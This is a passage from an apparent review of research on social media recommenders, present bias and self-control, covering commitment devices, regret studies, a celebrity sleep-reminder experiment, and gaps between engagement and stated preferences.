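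The estimated monetary loss from overuse is also small. The loss on unwanted minutes ranges from almost nothing to $1.09 an hour, so it averages about $0.55 an hour. At 24 unwanted minutes a day, a user loses $0.22 a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, which is close to the $4.20 that people would pay for the limits. The loss is about $80 a year, while the median Facebook user in the 13-country study wanted $31 to give up a single month. For the whole United States, the brief estimates the loss at $20.3 billion a year and cites estimates that individual platforms are each worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to their users.

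These figures are a good argument against banning social media, but a much weaker one for designing recommenders to maximize time. A recommender that lengthens sessions adds minutes at the margin, which are worth far less to users than the average minute. Participants gave up 39 per cent of their use when paid $2.50 an hour, which means they valued much of it at less than that. The calculation of the loss leaves out any effects that build up over years, such as greater peace of mind or lost contact with friends, because the experiment was too short to measure them.

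### Sessions people regret

Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, asked 21 people, most of them students, to rate their regret from 1 to 7 after each social media session for a week, which produced 1,445 ratings. They also asked whether people had spent more or less time than they intended. Regret was 0.76 points higher for sessions that went a standard deviation further beyond the intended time, compared with 0.36 points higher for sessions that were a standard deviation longer. When the researchers considered both together, the effect of length fell to 0.18, while the effect of exceeding the intended time barely changed.

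As in the two-system model, session length is a poor guide to harm. Ahmed and colleagues also cite a study of 86,402 app sessions by Lukoff and others, in which whether the person had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit predicted how meaningful and how problematic the session felt, while its length did not.

Regret was also about 0.3 points higher between midnight and 10 am, after accounting for those sessions being longer. It seemed higher when people had come straight from a work app, but with so few participants that difference may be due to chance. YouTube and TikTok had the highest average regret, and LinkedIn and X the lowest. Four-fifths of the variation in regret was between sessions by the same person rather than between people, so a platform can't simply sort its users into those who regret their use and those who don't.

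Given one session that a person regretted more than usual and one that she didn't, a model using records of her phone use before each session identified the more regretted one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding smartwatch data, such as heart rate and movement, raised this to 74 per cent.

Reinecke and Hofmann, cited by Ahmed and colleagues, found that more than half of social media sessions conflict with other important goals. But a conflict does not mean the person chose badly. A student who takes a ten-minute break from an essay may be right to take it. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, sessions averaged 4.19 on a scale comparing actual with intended time, where 4 is the midpoint, so they typically ran over by very little. The median session lasted 1.4 minutes. Most of the overuse probably happens in the minority of long sessions.

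People may also regret a session because they feel guilty after often hearing that scrolling is a waste of time, not because they broke a plan. In this study, people reported their intentions only after the session, in the same survey as their regret, so someone who felt guilty about an hour on TikTok could easily have wrongly remembered planning to spend only ten minutes. Asking people as they opened the app how long they planned to stay would have avoided this problem.

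Guilt explains some of Allcott and colleagues' results less well. If participants felt a general unease about screens, they should have wanted to cut back on most uses, but on average they wanted no change in their use of email, news or maps, and wanted slightly more music and podcasts. Guilt also gives people no obvious reason to mispredict their own use when they are paid to be accurate, though the prediction error was small. Someone might well pay $4.20 for limits to avoid feeling guilty, and then it is hard to say whether she wants to use her phone less or just to feel better about how much she uses it.

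## How users try to limit their own use, and what that shows

People who know they overuse their phones may not need a company or a government to protect them. They can delete the app, leave the phone in the kitchen or set a limit, and nobody else has to guess what they would want on reflection. In lecture slides, Laibson (2018) lists web-blocking software and removing a distracting app from an iPad among the commitments people commonly make, and, more doubtfully, buying a pint of ice cream rather than a gallon. In his harsher example, an academic promises to pay three colleagues $1,000 each if a draft isn't finished by 11:59 pm on Friday.

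If users can limit their own use effectively, there is less reason to change recommenders. Economists also treat setting such limits as evidence that users are aware of their self-control problems.

### Why anyone would pay for fewer options

A person whose preferences stay the same all day has no reason to pay to lose an option. The user without present bias, for whom the late hour of video is worth +1 at both noon and 11 pm, would lose 1 by blocking it. If the hour were worth −1 to him, he would go to bed without a block. John notes in *When Commitment Fails* that a sophisticated user, who knows she has present bias, should be willing to pay even for something that only makes the tempting option more expensive. Paying for a binding limit is therefore evidence that someone expects to lapse.

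The inference holds only if the limit brings no other benefit. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, counts only "pure" restrictions as commitments, which excludes savings accounts with tax advantages. A screen-time limit may also have other benefits, such as pleasing a partner. And in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, people pay to avoid the strain of resisting temptation. The woman whose evening was worth −3 with the app on her phone would pay to lock it away, even though she would have gone to bed anyway. Paying for a limit is better evidence of temptation than of overuse.

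### Why people who lapse may not ask for limits

In most experiments, only a minority of people chose to restrict themselves, and they rarely paid much to do it. Laibson also found very few commitment products for sale. One exception is the website stickK, which two economists created with a student they had recruited. Naivety can't fully explain the weak demand, since few people are completely naive about their self-control.

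Laibson's explanation is that a restriction also takes away the freedom to respond to events. In his model, someone has to do a task that takes about an hour, such as joining a pension plan. The hour is worth more to her on busy days, and she learns how much only when the day comes. Each day of delay costs her $5. She knows that her β is 0.7, a value Laibson takes from typical estimates.

Suppose the hour is equally likely to cost her anything from $0 to $40. If she commits today to doing the task tomorrow, it costs her $20 on average. If she doesn't commit, his equations imply that she will wait for a day when the hour costs less than about $14.70, and that the task will cost her about $16 in total, including the cost of delay. With perfect self-control, it would cost her $15. Her present bias therefore costs her only about $1, while a deadline of tomorrow would cost her about $4 more than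 procrastinating.

Committing to a deadline becomes more attractive when her days are more alike. If the hour always costs her between $15 and $25, going without a deadline costs her about $23, and a deadline saves her $3. But she won't set one if arranging it takes $5 worth of money and trouble. If she is partly naive and believes her β is 0.85, she expects going without a deadline to cost about $20.70, so she thinks a deadline would save her only 70 cents.

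A user deciding at noon whether to block her use from 11 pm to midnight faces the same trade-off. On a working night, the block leaves her 4 units better off. On a night when she can sleep late, the hour is worth 6 units to her and does no harm the next day, so the block leaves her 6 units worse off. A block she can't lift is worth setting only if more than three nights in five are working nights. She can exempt weekends in advance, but she can't foresee every exception, such as a Tuesday when a friend needs to talk.

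Weak demand for limits is poor evidence that people control themselves well. Laibson concludes that commitments may still attract users if they are free or nearly free. Consistent with this, people used the phone limits that Allcott and colleagues offered, which were free and which most people could override.

### Limits people choose by mistake

Strong demand for commitment can also mislead. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 unconditionally and $80 only if they visited at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. A member without self-control problems should always take the unconditional money, because she keeps the $80 however often she goes. Yet 64 per cent chose the condition at 8 visits, 49 per cent at 12 and 32 per cent at 16.

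Carrera and colleagues also offered people $80 on condition that they visit the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. About half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less. People with present bias go to the gym too little, so a penalty for going often would make their problem worse. The researchers checked whether participants had confused the two offers or stopped paying attention, but neither explained the result. They conclude that many people misjudge what such a contract is worth to them, and that some of the apparent demand for self-control is noise.

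Gym members who were made more aware of their self-control problems became less likely to accept the contracts to exercise more, the opposite of what the usual inference predicts. Randomly chosen members saw their own past attendance and learned that people at this gym tended to overestimate their visits. Presumably they accepted less often because they could now see that they might miss the target and lose the money. On average, people behaved as though their β was 0.55 but believed it was 0.84. Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who accepted the contracts ended up between $8 and $19 worse off on average, even though a randomly assigned incentive to make 12 visits raised attendance by 3.5 visits.

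They suggest a better measure of people's awareness of their self-control problems. Someone who expects to visit eight times should value an extra $1 per visit at $8. If she would give up $10 for it, the other $2 is what she will pay to make herself go more. By this measure, members valued each additional visit at between $1.78 and $3.00, and the value rose among those who had received the information. Allcott and colleagues made a similar calculation from how much people valued the bonus for using their phones less, and also found evidence of self-control problems. Their conclusion therefore doesn't rest only on demand for limits, which is reassuring because that demand was so noisy at the gym.

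A partly naive person can also choose a real limit that is too weak. Suppose the woman with a β of 0.5 believes it is 0.55, and agrees to pay a penalty of 1 the next day if she watches after eleven. She expects the late hour to be worth 6 − 0.55 × 11 = −0.05, so she expects to go to bed. At eleven it is actually worth 6 − 0.5 × 11 = +0.5, so she watches and pays the penalty. Judged from noon, this leaves her 5 units worse off instead of 4. A penalty of 3 would have been enough to stop her from watching.

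Something like this may have happened to the savers in the experiment reported in John's *When Commitment Fails*. People on low incomes chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for missing it. Bank savings rose substantially on average, but 55 per cent of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they set their penalties too low.

### Limits that are easy to break

These results are stronger evidence against harsh limits than against mild ones. Economists call a commitment soft if people can break it with little penalty or effort, like a phone limit the user can extend with a tap. According to the economists Ek and Samahita, most researchers have worried that over-optimistic people ask for too little commitment. One of the studies they cite in favour of more commitment is a 2021 paper by Hoong. Its randomized experiment found that people used social media more than they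 predicted or wanted to, and that limits could help them cut down.

Bettega, Crosetto and colleagues (2024) had 1,527 people, chosen to resemble a large gambling company's customers, play a risk-taking game online. People took fewer risks when asked to set a limit, even when the limit turned out not to be binding, and hard limits reduced risk-taking only slightly further. Perhaps choosing a number is enough to make people think about their plan. The game took only a few minutes, so the study can't show whether the effect would last over months of phone use.

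An app called one sec shows a pop-up when users try to open apps they want to open less often. The pop-up makes them wait briefly, asks them to reflect, and lets them cancel. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023), 280 people used it for six weeks and abandoned 36 per cent of their attempts to open the chosen apps. According to TIME, the total reduction in how often they opened those apps was 57 per cent over the six weeks, partly because they also tried to open them less often. Together, the figures imply that attempts fell by about a third.

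Users could still open the app by waiting a few seconds, but more than a third of the time they did not. Either the visit was worth less to them than the wait, or the pop-up reminded them of something they would rather do. Both explanations suggest that many visits begin with little thought. Without the pop-up, the platform would have recorded each abandoned visit as a sign of interest.

The participants had chosen to install the app, so they were probably unusually keen to cut down. People are also likely to install it when their use is at its worst, and some of them would have improved without it. Frederik Riedel, who co-wrote the study, makes the app. *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*, a dissertation, describes an online experiment with 500 people that also found reduced use and greater satisfaction with that use, and a follow-up of 1,039 users over an average of 13 weeks.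 These results are encouraging for people who want help, but they don't show how many of a platform's users would ever look for it.

### The sleep reminder in detail

The tools described so far sit outside the feed, so the recommender doesn't control them. Luo and colleagues studied a reminder that the platform placed inside the feed, the celebrity campaign that increased late-night viewing. Its failure shows what can happen when a company runs a well-being measure through the same system that learns what keeps people watching. Users hadn't asked for the reminder, so the result doesn't show that limits people set for themselves will fail.

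The platform is one of the largest short-video services in China, with more than 400 million daily users. Its average user spends 1.8 hours a day on the app and sees about 400 videos. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 and used clips of under 30 seconds in which 28 celebrities spoke to the viewer as a friend might. The platform assigned a tenth of its users to the treatment, and the researchers compared 100,000 of them with 100,000 others.

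The platform boosted the clips' ranking scores only until a user had one clip in her feed, so the campaign changed at most one recommendation per person. Only 18 per cent of the treated group saw a reminder, against 2 per cent of the others, so the rise of nearly 15 per cent in the whole treated group's late-night use came from a minority of its members. Luo and colleagues estimate that seeing a reminder raised a person's late-night use by 93 per cent. That figure probably overstates the change for a typical late-night viewer, because the baseline average includes people who were never on the app at that hour, and those who saw a clip presumably watched much more than average to begin with.

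After the campaign, the treated group's total use stayed 0.8 to 1 per cent higher for six weeks. Its late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues believe the reminders revealed an unmet demand for celebrity videos that the recommender had failed to find in normal operation. They argue that a system that underestimates how much a user likes such videos rarely shows them to her, so it gets too little evidence to correct its estimate. They call this an "inaction zone" and argue that the bonus pushed the system out of it.

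Luo and colleagues give several pieces of evidence for this. People who never used the app between 1 and 5 am were unaffected, so the bonus worked as intended. Live broadcasts, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, gained no viewers. The feed's contents also changed for at least eight weeks. Games took up about 4 per cent more of it than before and anime about 2.5 per cent more, while books lost about 2.4 per cent. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign gained the most. People also became slightly more likely to watch almost everything the system offered them, which Luo and colleagues attribute to better choices of videos within each category. If the clips had worked only as advertising for celebrities, the increase should have been larger for related videos.

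The explanation is plausible, but the researchers couldn't look inside the system to see what it had learned. Celebrity videos gained less than games, with increases of 1.5 per cent during the campaign and 0.6 per cent afterwards, which is odd if the system had discovered a hidden taste for celebrities. Under the theory, the system should also learn most about people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

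Habit could explain some of the persistence. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the bonus's effect remained in the three weeks after it ended. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, between a quarter and a half of the effect on late-night use remained in the following weeks. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed. But someone who gets used to staying up may also see a different mix of videos at 3 am, which would change the average contents of her feed even if the system had learned nothing. Neither habit nor a different mix of videos explains why a reminder to sleep initially kept people up.

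Luo and colleagues point out that companies could deliberately run similar campaigns to find out what users would watch more of, and acknowledge that this conflicts with the purpose of a sleep reminder. Short tests of these reminders are also unreliable, because a company that measured only whether people closed the app after the clip would miss how the recommender later used their reactions.

### Steering the feed by refusing

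Users can also try to improve the feed by choosing what to engage with. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead they must look for this to be worthwhile. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has two systems. Her reflective system determines whether she starts an item, and her impulsive system determines how long she stays. The algorithm is designed to keep her there as long as possible.

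Users first commit to a strategy, meaning how often they will accept each kind of item, and the algorithm then chooses its best response. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The algorithm has the strategy for each type of user but not the type of the user it is serving, so it updates its estimate of her type each time she accepts or refuses an item.

Shirali gives the example of someone who opens a music service to hear calm music while she works, but who is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose that while she is working, a session of calm music is worth 10 to her and lasts four songs, while a session of the singer's music is worth 8 and lasts ten. If most people want the singer, the algorithm will recommend the singer first, and if the listener always accepts, it will keep doing so.

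If she refuses, she gets nothing this time, but the algorithm learns that she is working and offers calm music from then on. She gives up 8 now in exchange for an extra 2 in every later session. With a discount factor of γ per session, refusing pays if

2γ/(1 − γ) > 8

which means γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses the requirement as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of sessions she takes into account. In general it must exceed

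value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

Here the minimum horizon, which Shirali calls the burden of alignment, is 10/(10 − 8) = 5. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, so the algorithm achieves its objective even though she moved first. If the singer were worth 5 to her, a horizon of 2 would be enough, but if the singer were worth 9.5, she would need 20. Steering is hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. She then loses little in each session, but the losses add up over a year.

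The burden disappears if enough other people want calm music, because the algorithm then recommends it without her having to train it. How well she can protect herself therefore depends on who else uses the service.

The user in Shirali's model discounts the future at a constant rate, so she never reverses a plan. Present bias would make steering the feed harder. With a β of 0.5, later gains count for half as much, and she needs a horizon of 9 instead of 5. People with self-control problems may well be the least able to train a feed this way.

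A button that signals disinterest reduces the burden, provided pressing it takes the user a little effort. Suppose that effort lowers her payoff by 0.2. She can press the button and still accept the singer almost four times in ten, because at that rate calm music remains the better choice for the algorithm. The first session is worth about 0.4 × 8 − 0.2 = 3 to her instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. X's "not interested" button is roughly this kind of signal.

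The button helps less when the tempting item is more tempting. If the singer kept her listening for 40 songs, she could accept only one session in ten without the algorithm going back to the singer, and the required horizon would fall only to 4.7. The button also has to take little effort to use, since one hidden behind several menus would save her no effort.

Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has a perfect model of their strategies, but tests neither assumption on real people. Shirali does cite work by Haupt, Cen and others, who found that users change their behaviour to influence later recommendations. If many people already do this, some clicks that a platform treats as simple preferences are attempts to train it, and some people who never set a time limit may be protecting themselves this way instead.

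## Whether clicks and watch time track impulse or considered interest

Allcott and colleagues measured how much longer people used their apps than they wanted to. But a recommender also learns from which items people pick, and someone can spend too long on an app even if she would have picked the same items on reflection. Researchers have looked for impulse in these picks by comparing people's choices for tonight with their choices for later, and by comparing what people engage with to what they say they want.

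### Films for tonight and films for later

In 1999, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman ran the first laboratory comparison of the films people choose to watch immediately and the films they choose for a later day. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) reports that people in the study preferred undemanding films more often when choosing for immediate viewing.

Milkman and colleagues looked for the same pattern among customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. Subscribers paid a flat monthly fee with no late fees and could have three films at home at once. Each subscriber kept an online queue of films in the order she wanted them, and when she sent one back, Quickflix posted the next. So she ranked the films in advance but chose which to watch on the evening itself. The records cover 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals between March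 and June 2006.

To find out which films people felt they ought to watch, the researchers paid 145 Americans to rate films on long-term value and, separately, on short-term appeal. Subtracting the second rating from the first gives a rough measure of how much more enriching than tempting a film is. The participants rated 500 of Quickflix's films, and the researchers estimated scores for the other 17,000 or so from features such as genre and age. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about fighting in Papua New Guinea, scored highest, and *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film, scored lowest.

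Customers kept worthy films longer. The same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* an estimated 17 per cent longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, a difference of about a day and a half. A more direct test uses 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had ranked one above the other and apparently had at home together. Customers returned the lower-ranked film first in 12 per cent of pairs. They did so in 13.3 per cent of pairs when the higher-ranked film was the worthier of the two, and in 11.3 per cent when it was the less worthy.

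The difference between these two rates separates present bias from changing taste. An ordinary change of mood should reverse a ranking as often when the thriller is on top as when the documentary is, whereas present bias should reverse it more often when the documentary is on top. The difference was 2 percentage points, or 1.3 after the researchers adjusted for film length and differences between customers. Present bias therefore seems to have changed only one or two in every hundred of these choices.

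The true effect is probably larger. Some customers must have watched the first film before the second arrived, so they could not reverse their ranking, and imprecise score estimates add noise to the comparison. A reversal also shows up only when the two systems disagree about the films on the shelf, all of which the customer chose herself.

Milkman and colleagues considered other reasons why customers might keep worthy films longer. Customers might love these films and lend them to friends, but worthier films were slightly less popular, and in a survey of 121 DVD renters only 4 per cent gave that reason. About 31 per cent said they kept the worthy film for an evening when they were in the mood for it, which could be sensible. Nearly 65 per cent said the other film was more appealing when it was time to watch one. The researchers take that answer as a sign of present bias, though someone whose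 taste had changed would say the same.

The researchers' main argument against a rational explanation for the delay is that it shrank with experience. Customers who had rented more films delayed worthy ones less, by about 38 per cent for each standard deviation of experience, and they didn't stop renting them. But when the researchers analysed 1,900 frequent renters individually, the delay shrank for only 51.4 per cent of them. They report this as significant, yet if the delay were equally likely to shrink or grow, a share at least this high would occur by chance more than 10 per cent of the time. If people do learn, that is good news for naive users. However, an unwatched disc at home is a visible reminder of a broken plan, and users of a feed have no such reminder.

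Magazine prices suggest a similar pattern. Milkman and colleagues cite research by Oster and Scott Morton, who found that subscriptions cost more, relative to the newsstand price, for worthy magazines than for magazines people might buy on impulse. Readers planning a year ahead apparently value worthy magazines more than newsstand buyers do.

Even a small bias towards tempting items can matter in a recommender, because ranking turns small differences in score into large differences in what people see. This happened in Anwar and colleagues' example, where the short clip narrowly outscored the popular science video.

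### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Twitter has no queue in which users say what they plan to read, so researchers have to ask them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

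Users choose whom to follow, so comparing the ranked tweets with the latest ones shows what the ranking adds to that choice. The differences are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the ranked tweets scored higher.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

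The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test ranking algorithms for whether users return, but people felt more of all four emotions surveyed, including happiness.

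An advantage of 0.06 standard deviations would move a typical tweet from the 50th percentile of what people want to about the 52nd. Milli and colleagues report that, in Twitter's own tests, the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform. Guess and colleagues' main results left out satisfaction, but the answers from Milli and colleagues' participants suggest that, on Twitter at least, people hardly preferred the tweets selected by the ranking, and that they preferred the unranked political tweets. But participants judged ten tweets from each list rather than a whole session, and a feed can satisfy people in ways that ratings of single tweets don't capture.

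The researchers built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed was happier and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from showing users fewer tweets from their opponents, and the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking.

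When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and people didn't see more from their own side. The feed had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected. A larger pool might have included civil posts by opponents that people wanted to read. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general.

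Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to the most prolific posters and to toxic posts. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and participants still reported enjoying the platform in weekly surveys. This suggests that toxic posts were not part of what people wanted from a feed, since enjoyment should otherwise have fallen.

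### Whether automatic behaviour carries more bias

*Automating Automaticity*, a 2023 working paper by Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan, argues that biases are strongest when people act quickly and without thinking. An algorithm that learns from passive behaviour, such as lingering on a post, should therefore pick up more bias than one that learns from deliberate behaviour. According to Milli and colleagues' summary of the paper's evidence, ranking by engagement on Facebook increased people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preferences reduced it.

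Milli and colleagues found the opposite for politics, since their stated-preference feed showed people less from the other side. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. Both findings could easily be right, because someone may scroll past people of another religion without meaning to, and be ashamed to learn it, yet willingly say he doesn't want to hear from the other party. Ranking by what people say they want would then correct only the biases they disown, so a platform that wants people to see opposing views couldn't rely on their considered judgement for that.

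### Feeds people built by hand

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, which included unreliable outlets, conspiracy pages and strongly partisan pages, but they didn't engage more with the high-quality sources.

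The researchers interviewed only people who showed such a gap, because they wanted to learn how people explain it. Of 38 people who were otherwise eligible, 34 showed it, but the test was easy to meet. People counted as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news after giving that kind of content one coin or none. Participants had ten coins to divide among eight posts, an average of 1.25 each, so a person who spread her coins almost evenly and tapped one partisan post could qualify.

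In the interviews, 20 of these people chose a fictional user, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and built a feed for that user from 15 posts. Kim and colleagues compared each feed with a ranking of the same posts by the engagement they had originally received on Facebook. The hand-built feeds overlapped with that ranking less than randomly generated feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Since a random order neither favours nor avoids popular posts, participants tended to push down the posts that had drawn the most engagement. Four of the 20 built feeds closer to the engagement ranking, two of them on purpose. One reasoned that a company's goal is to keep people on its site.

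This result is weaker evidence of impulse than it appears. The engagement ranking reflects what the public reacted to, so the study doesn't compare a participant's impulses with her own considered views. She may want different things than the average Facebook user does. Kim and colleagues also had participants choose for fictional users so that they wouldn't adjust their answers to look good, but it is easy to recommend balanced news to a stranger. That may explain why the hand-built feeds mixed political views about as much as the engagement ranking did, whereas Milli and colleagues' participants, asked what they themselves wanted to see, preferred to see less of their political opponents.

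### Engagement that means something else

Some engagement is neither impulsive nor an endorsement. In *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) held seven design workshops with 21 people who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. They use "entanglement" to mean that people can't connect what they do on a platform, how their feed changes in response, and how they end up feeling. They identify six types of failure, of which hiding, guessing and flattening occur when people try to tell the system something, and dangling, overloading and disempowering occur when people try to make sense of what it does.

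When asked to design a better platform, workshop participants wanted to add context to their engagement so that the system could interpret it correctly. A person might watch a distressing video to the end because she is worried about whoever made it, and the system would log strong interest. On this account, the system misinterprets her behavior, and more self-control wouldn't help her. Many such users also can't realistically leave, because social media is their best source of support. The workshops were small and most participants were young, so they can't show how common these misinterpretations are.

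A reply can come from the reflective system, since writing a rebuttal takes thought, and still mislead a ranking algorithm. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* finds that X's ranking amplifies posts that conflict with many users' own values, especially those of Democrats. One possible reason is that Democrats reply to such posts to object, and the algorithm learns to show them more of the same. The researchers haven't tested this explanation causally. If it is right, X's formula makes the problem worse, because it weights a reply far more heavily than a like.

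### A gap with no impulse at all

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a user who has no self-control problem and always picks the option worth most to her. The platform shows her two items at a time, and she takes one of them or does something else, which is worth 0 on average. Popular items are worth the same to everybody on average, say 1. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small share p of people, the fans, and −1 to everyone else, so their average value is 0. Each option also gets a random boost or penalty on the day. If the two items are worth V₁ and V₂, then

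chance that she picks one of them = (e^V₁ + e^V₂)/(1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

her expected gain = ln(1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

Suppose one person in ten is a fan, so a niche item is worth 9 to her.

| The platform shows | User | Chance she picks an item | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular items | Anyone | 84% | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | Fan | almost 100% | 9.00 |
| One popular, one niche | Not a fan | 76% | 1.41 |
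| One popular, one niche | Average | 78% | 2.17 |

On a single evening, offering two popular items produces more engagement than offering one popular and one niche item, but the mixed pair leaves users better off on average. A fan of the niche item gains almost five times as much when it is offered, but her engagement can rise only from 84 to 100 per cent, because the log records at most one pick however much she enjoys it.

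A platform that considers future visits could show each user a niche item once and stop showing it to those who pass it over. Besbes and colleagues prove that, for any given degree of patience, this still reduces engagement if fans are rare enough. The reduction is small because users who aren't fans pass over the item about nine times in ten, so the platform usually needs only one try. If the platform values each visit at 99 per cent of the one before and fans are very rare, the experiment reduces engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises users' total gain by 53 per cent.

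The 53 per cent figure depends on assuming that each fan gains more when fans are rarer. If one person in a thousand is a fan, the niche item has to be worth 999 times as much to her as a popular item, and few videos can be worth that much. In simulations with less extreme values, which the platform didn't know in advance, Besbes and colleagues still found large gains for users with little loss of engagement, as long as fans were fairly rare.

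Time limits and reminders would not help this user, because she would make the same choices at noon as at 11 pm. She needs the platform to try showing her unfamiliar items, much as the celebrity campaign may have done by accident for users whose tastes the recommender had underestimated.

### What would identify impulse

People's answers can also differ from their clicks for reasons other than poor self-control. A reader who clicks on a misleading headline and then says she doesn't want such articles was deceived, and may have no self-control problem. A participant who tells a researcher that she wants fewer angry political posts may be trying to look good. These explanations lead to different predictions about what people choose in advance or how they rate content privately afterwards.

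| Why engagement and judgement differ | If she chooses the day before | If she rates it privately afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse | She picks the more worthwhile item | She rates it lower than her click suggests |
| Misleading headline | She still picks it | She rates it lower than her click suggests |
| Answers meant to look good | She still picks it if nobody is watching | She rates it as highly as her click suggests |
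| Replies meant as objections | She still wants to object | She rates it low |
| Engagement counts uses and misses their value | She makes the same choice | Her ratings differ widely between items that each earned one click |

Choices made in advance can separate impulse from deception, which ratings can't, because a misleading headline is just as convincing when people choose ahead of time. Of the studies in this section, only those on films observed such choices. The Twitter and news studies found gaps between what people engage with and what they say they want, but all five causes could have contributed.

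Choosing in advance isn't a perfect test of considered interest, because someone might queue a documentary just to feel like a person who watches documentaries. But at Quickflix, an unwatched documentary took up one of her three places, leaving less room for films she would watch.

Agan and colleagues' idea suggests another test. If impulse distorts a feed, the distortion should be greater when the algorithm learns from lingering than when it learns from more deliberate acts such as following an account. Because the test relies only on behaviour, people trying to look good in their answers couldn't produce this pattern, although misleading headlines might produce some of it.

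A platform could apply the film researchers' method. It could randomly split users into two groups, offering one a list of videos at noon to choose from for that evening and offering the other the same list in the evening. If the noon group chose more lectures and fewer clips, the difference would measure how much the platform's evening data reflect impulse. The platform would also need to check what the noon group watched, since they might, like the DVD renters, choose a lecture and leave it unwatched.

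## Autoplay, infinite scroll and variable rewards

How long people spend watching a given set of videos can depend on what the app does when each one ends. Interface researchers use the term "attention capture patterns" for designs that prolong a visit. *A Necessary Evil* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 43 papers that identified eleven such patterns, including autoplay, endless scrolling, pulling down a page to refresh it, and notifications that bring people back. Some of these patterns are now the subject of lawsuits and new laws.

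### What happens when a video ends

On Netflix, a button for the next episode appears as the credits approach. With autoplay on, which is the default, the episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes. With autoplay off, the button still appears, but the episode starts only if the viewer presses it. The viewer has the same options either way, but autoplay requires action to stop watching rather than to continue.

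Suppose finding the remote and pressing a button takes 1.5 units of effort. At 11 pm, the late hour of video from the earlier example is worth +1 to the woman with present bias. Without autoplay, watching would take more effort than it is worth to her, so she goes to bed, as she planned at noon. With autoplay, she watches. A viewer who is tired of the series and values another hour at −1 also keeps watching, because stopping would take 1.5 units of effort. With these numbers, the default determines whether viewers watch any hour worth between −1.5 and +1.5 to them at the moment of choice, whether or not watching is a lapse. The man without present bias, who values the late hour at +1 at noon as well, also goes to bed if autoplay is off, and misses something he wanted.

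An infinite feed loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model, reaching the bottom of a page would give the reflective system an extra chance to end the visit. In the feed with a moreishness of 0.9, the user wants five items and overruns by an average of nine. If the feed stopped after every tenth item until she tapped for more, and she always thought before tapping, her average overrun would fall to about four items and her utility would rise from 1 to about 6.

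Assuming that a user always thinks before tapping for more is optimistic. If the pull of a clip lasts 11 minutes, as Renjie Bao estimates for short dramas, many people would tap on impulse. People probably don't deliberate over the swipe that TikTok already requires to move to the next video, even though it could count as consent.

### Rewards that come unpredictably

In research on animal learning, a variable-ratio schedule gives a reward after an unpredictable number of responses. A pigeon on such a schedule pecks fast, hardly pauses, and keeps pecking long after the food stops. Critics of social media compare this to refreshing a feed, since most refreshes bring little of interest, but an occasional one brings a message or a very funny video.

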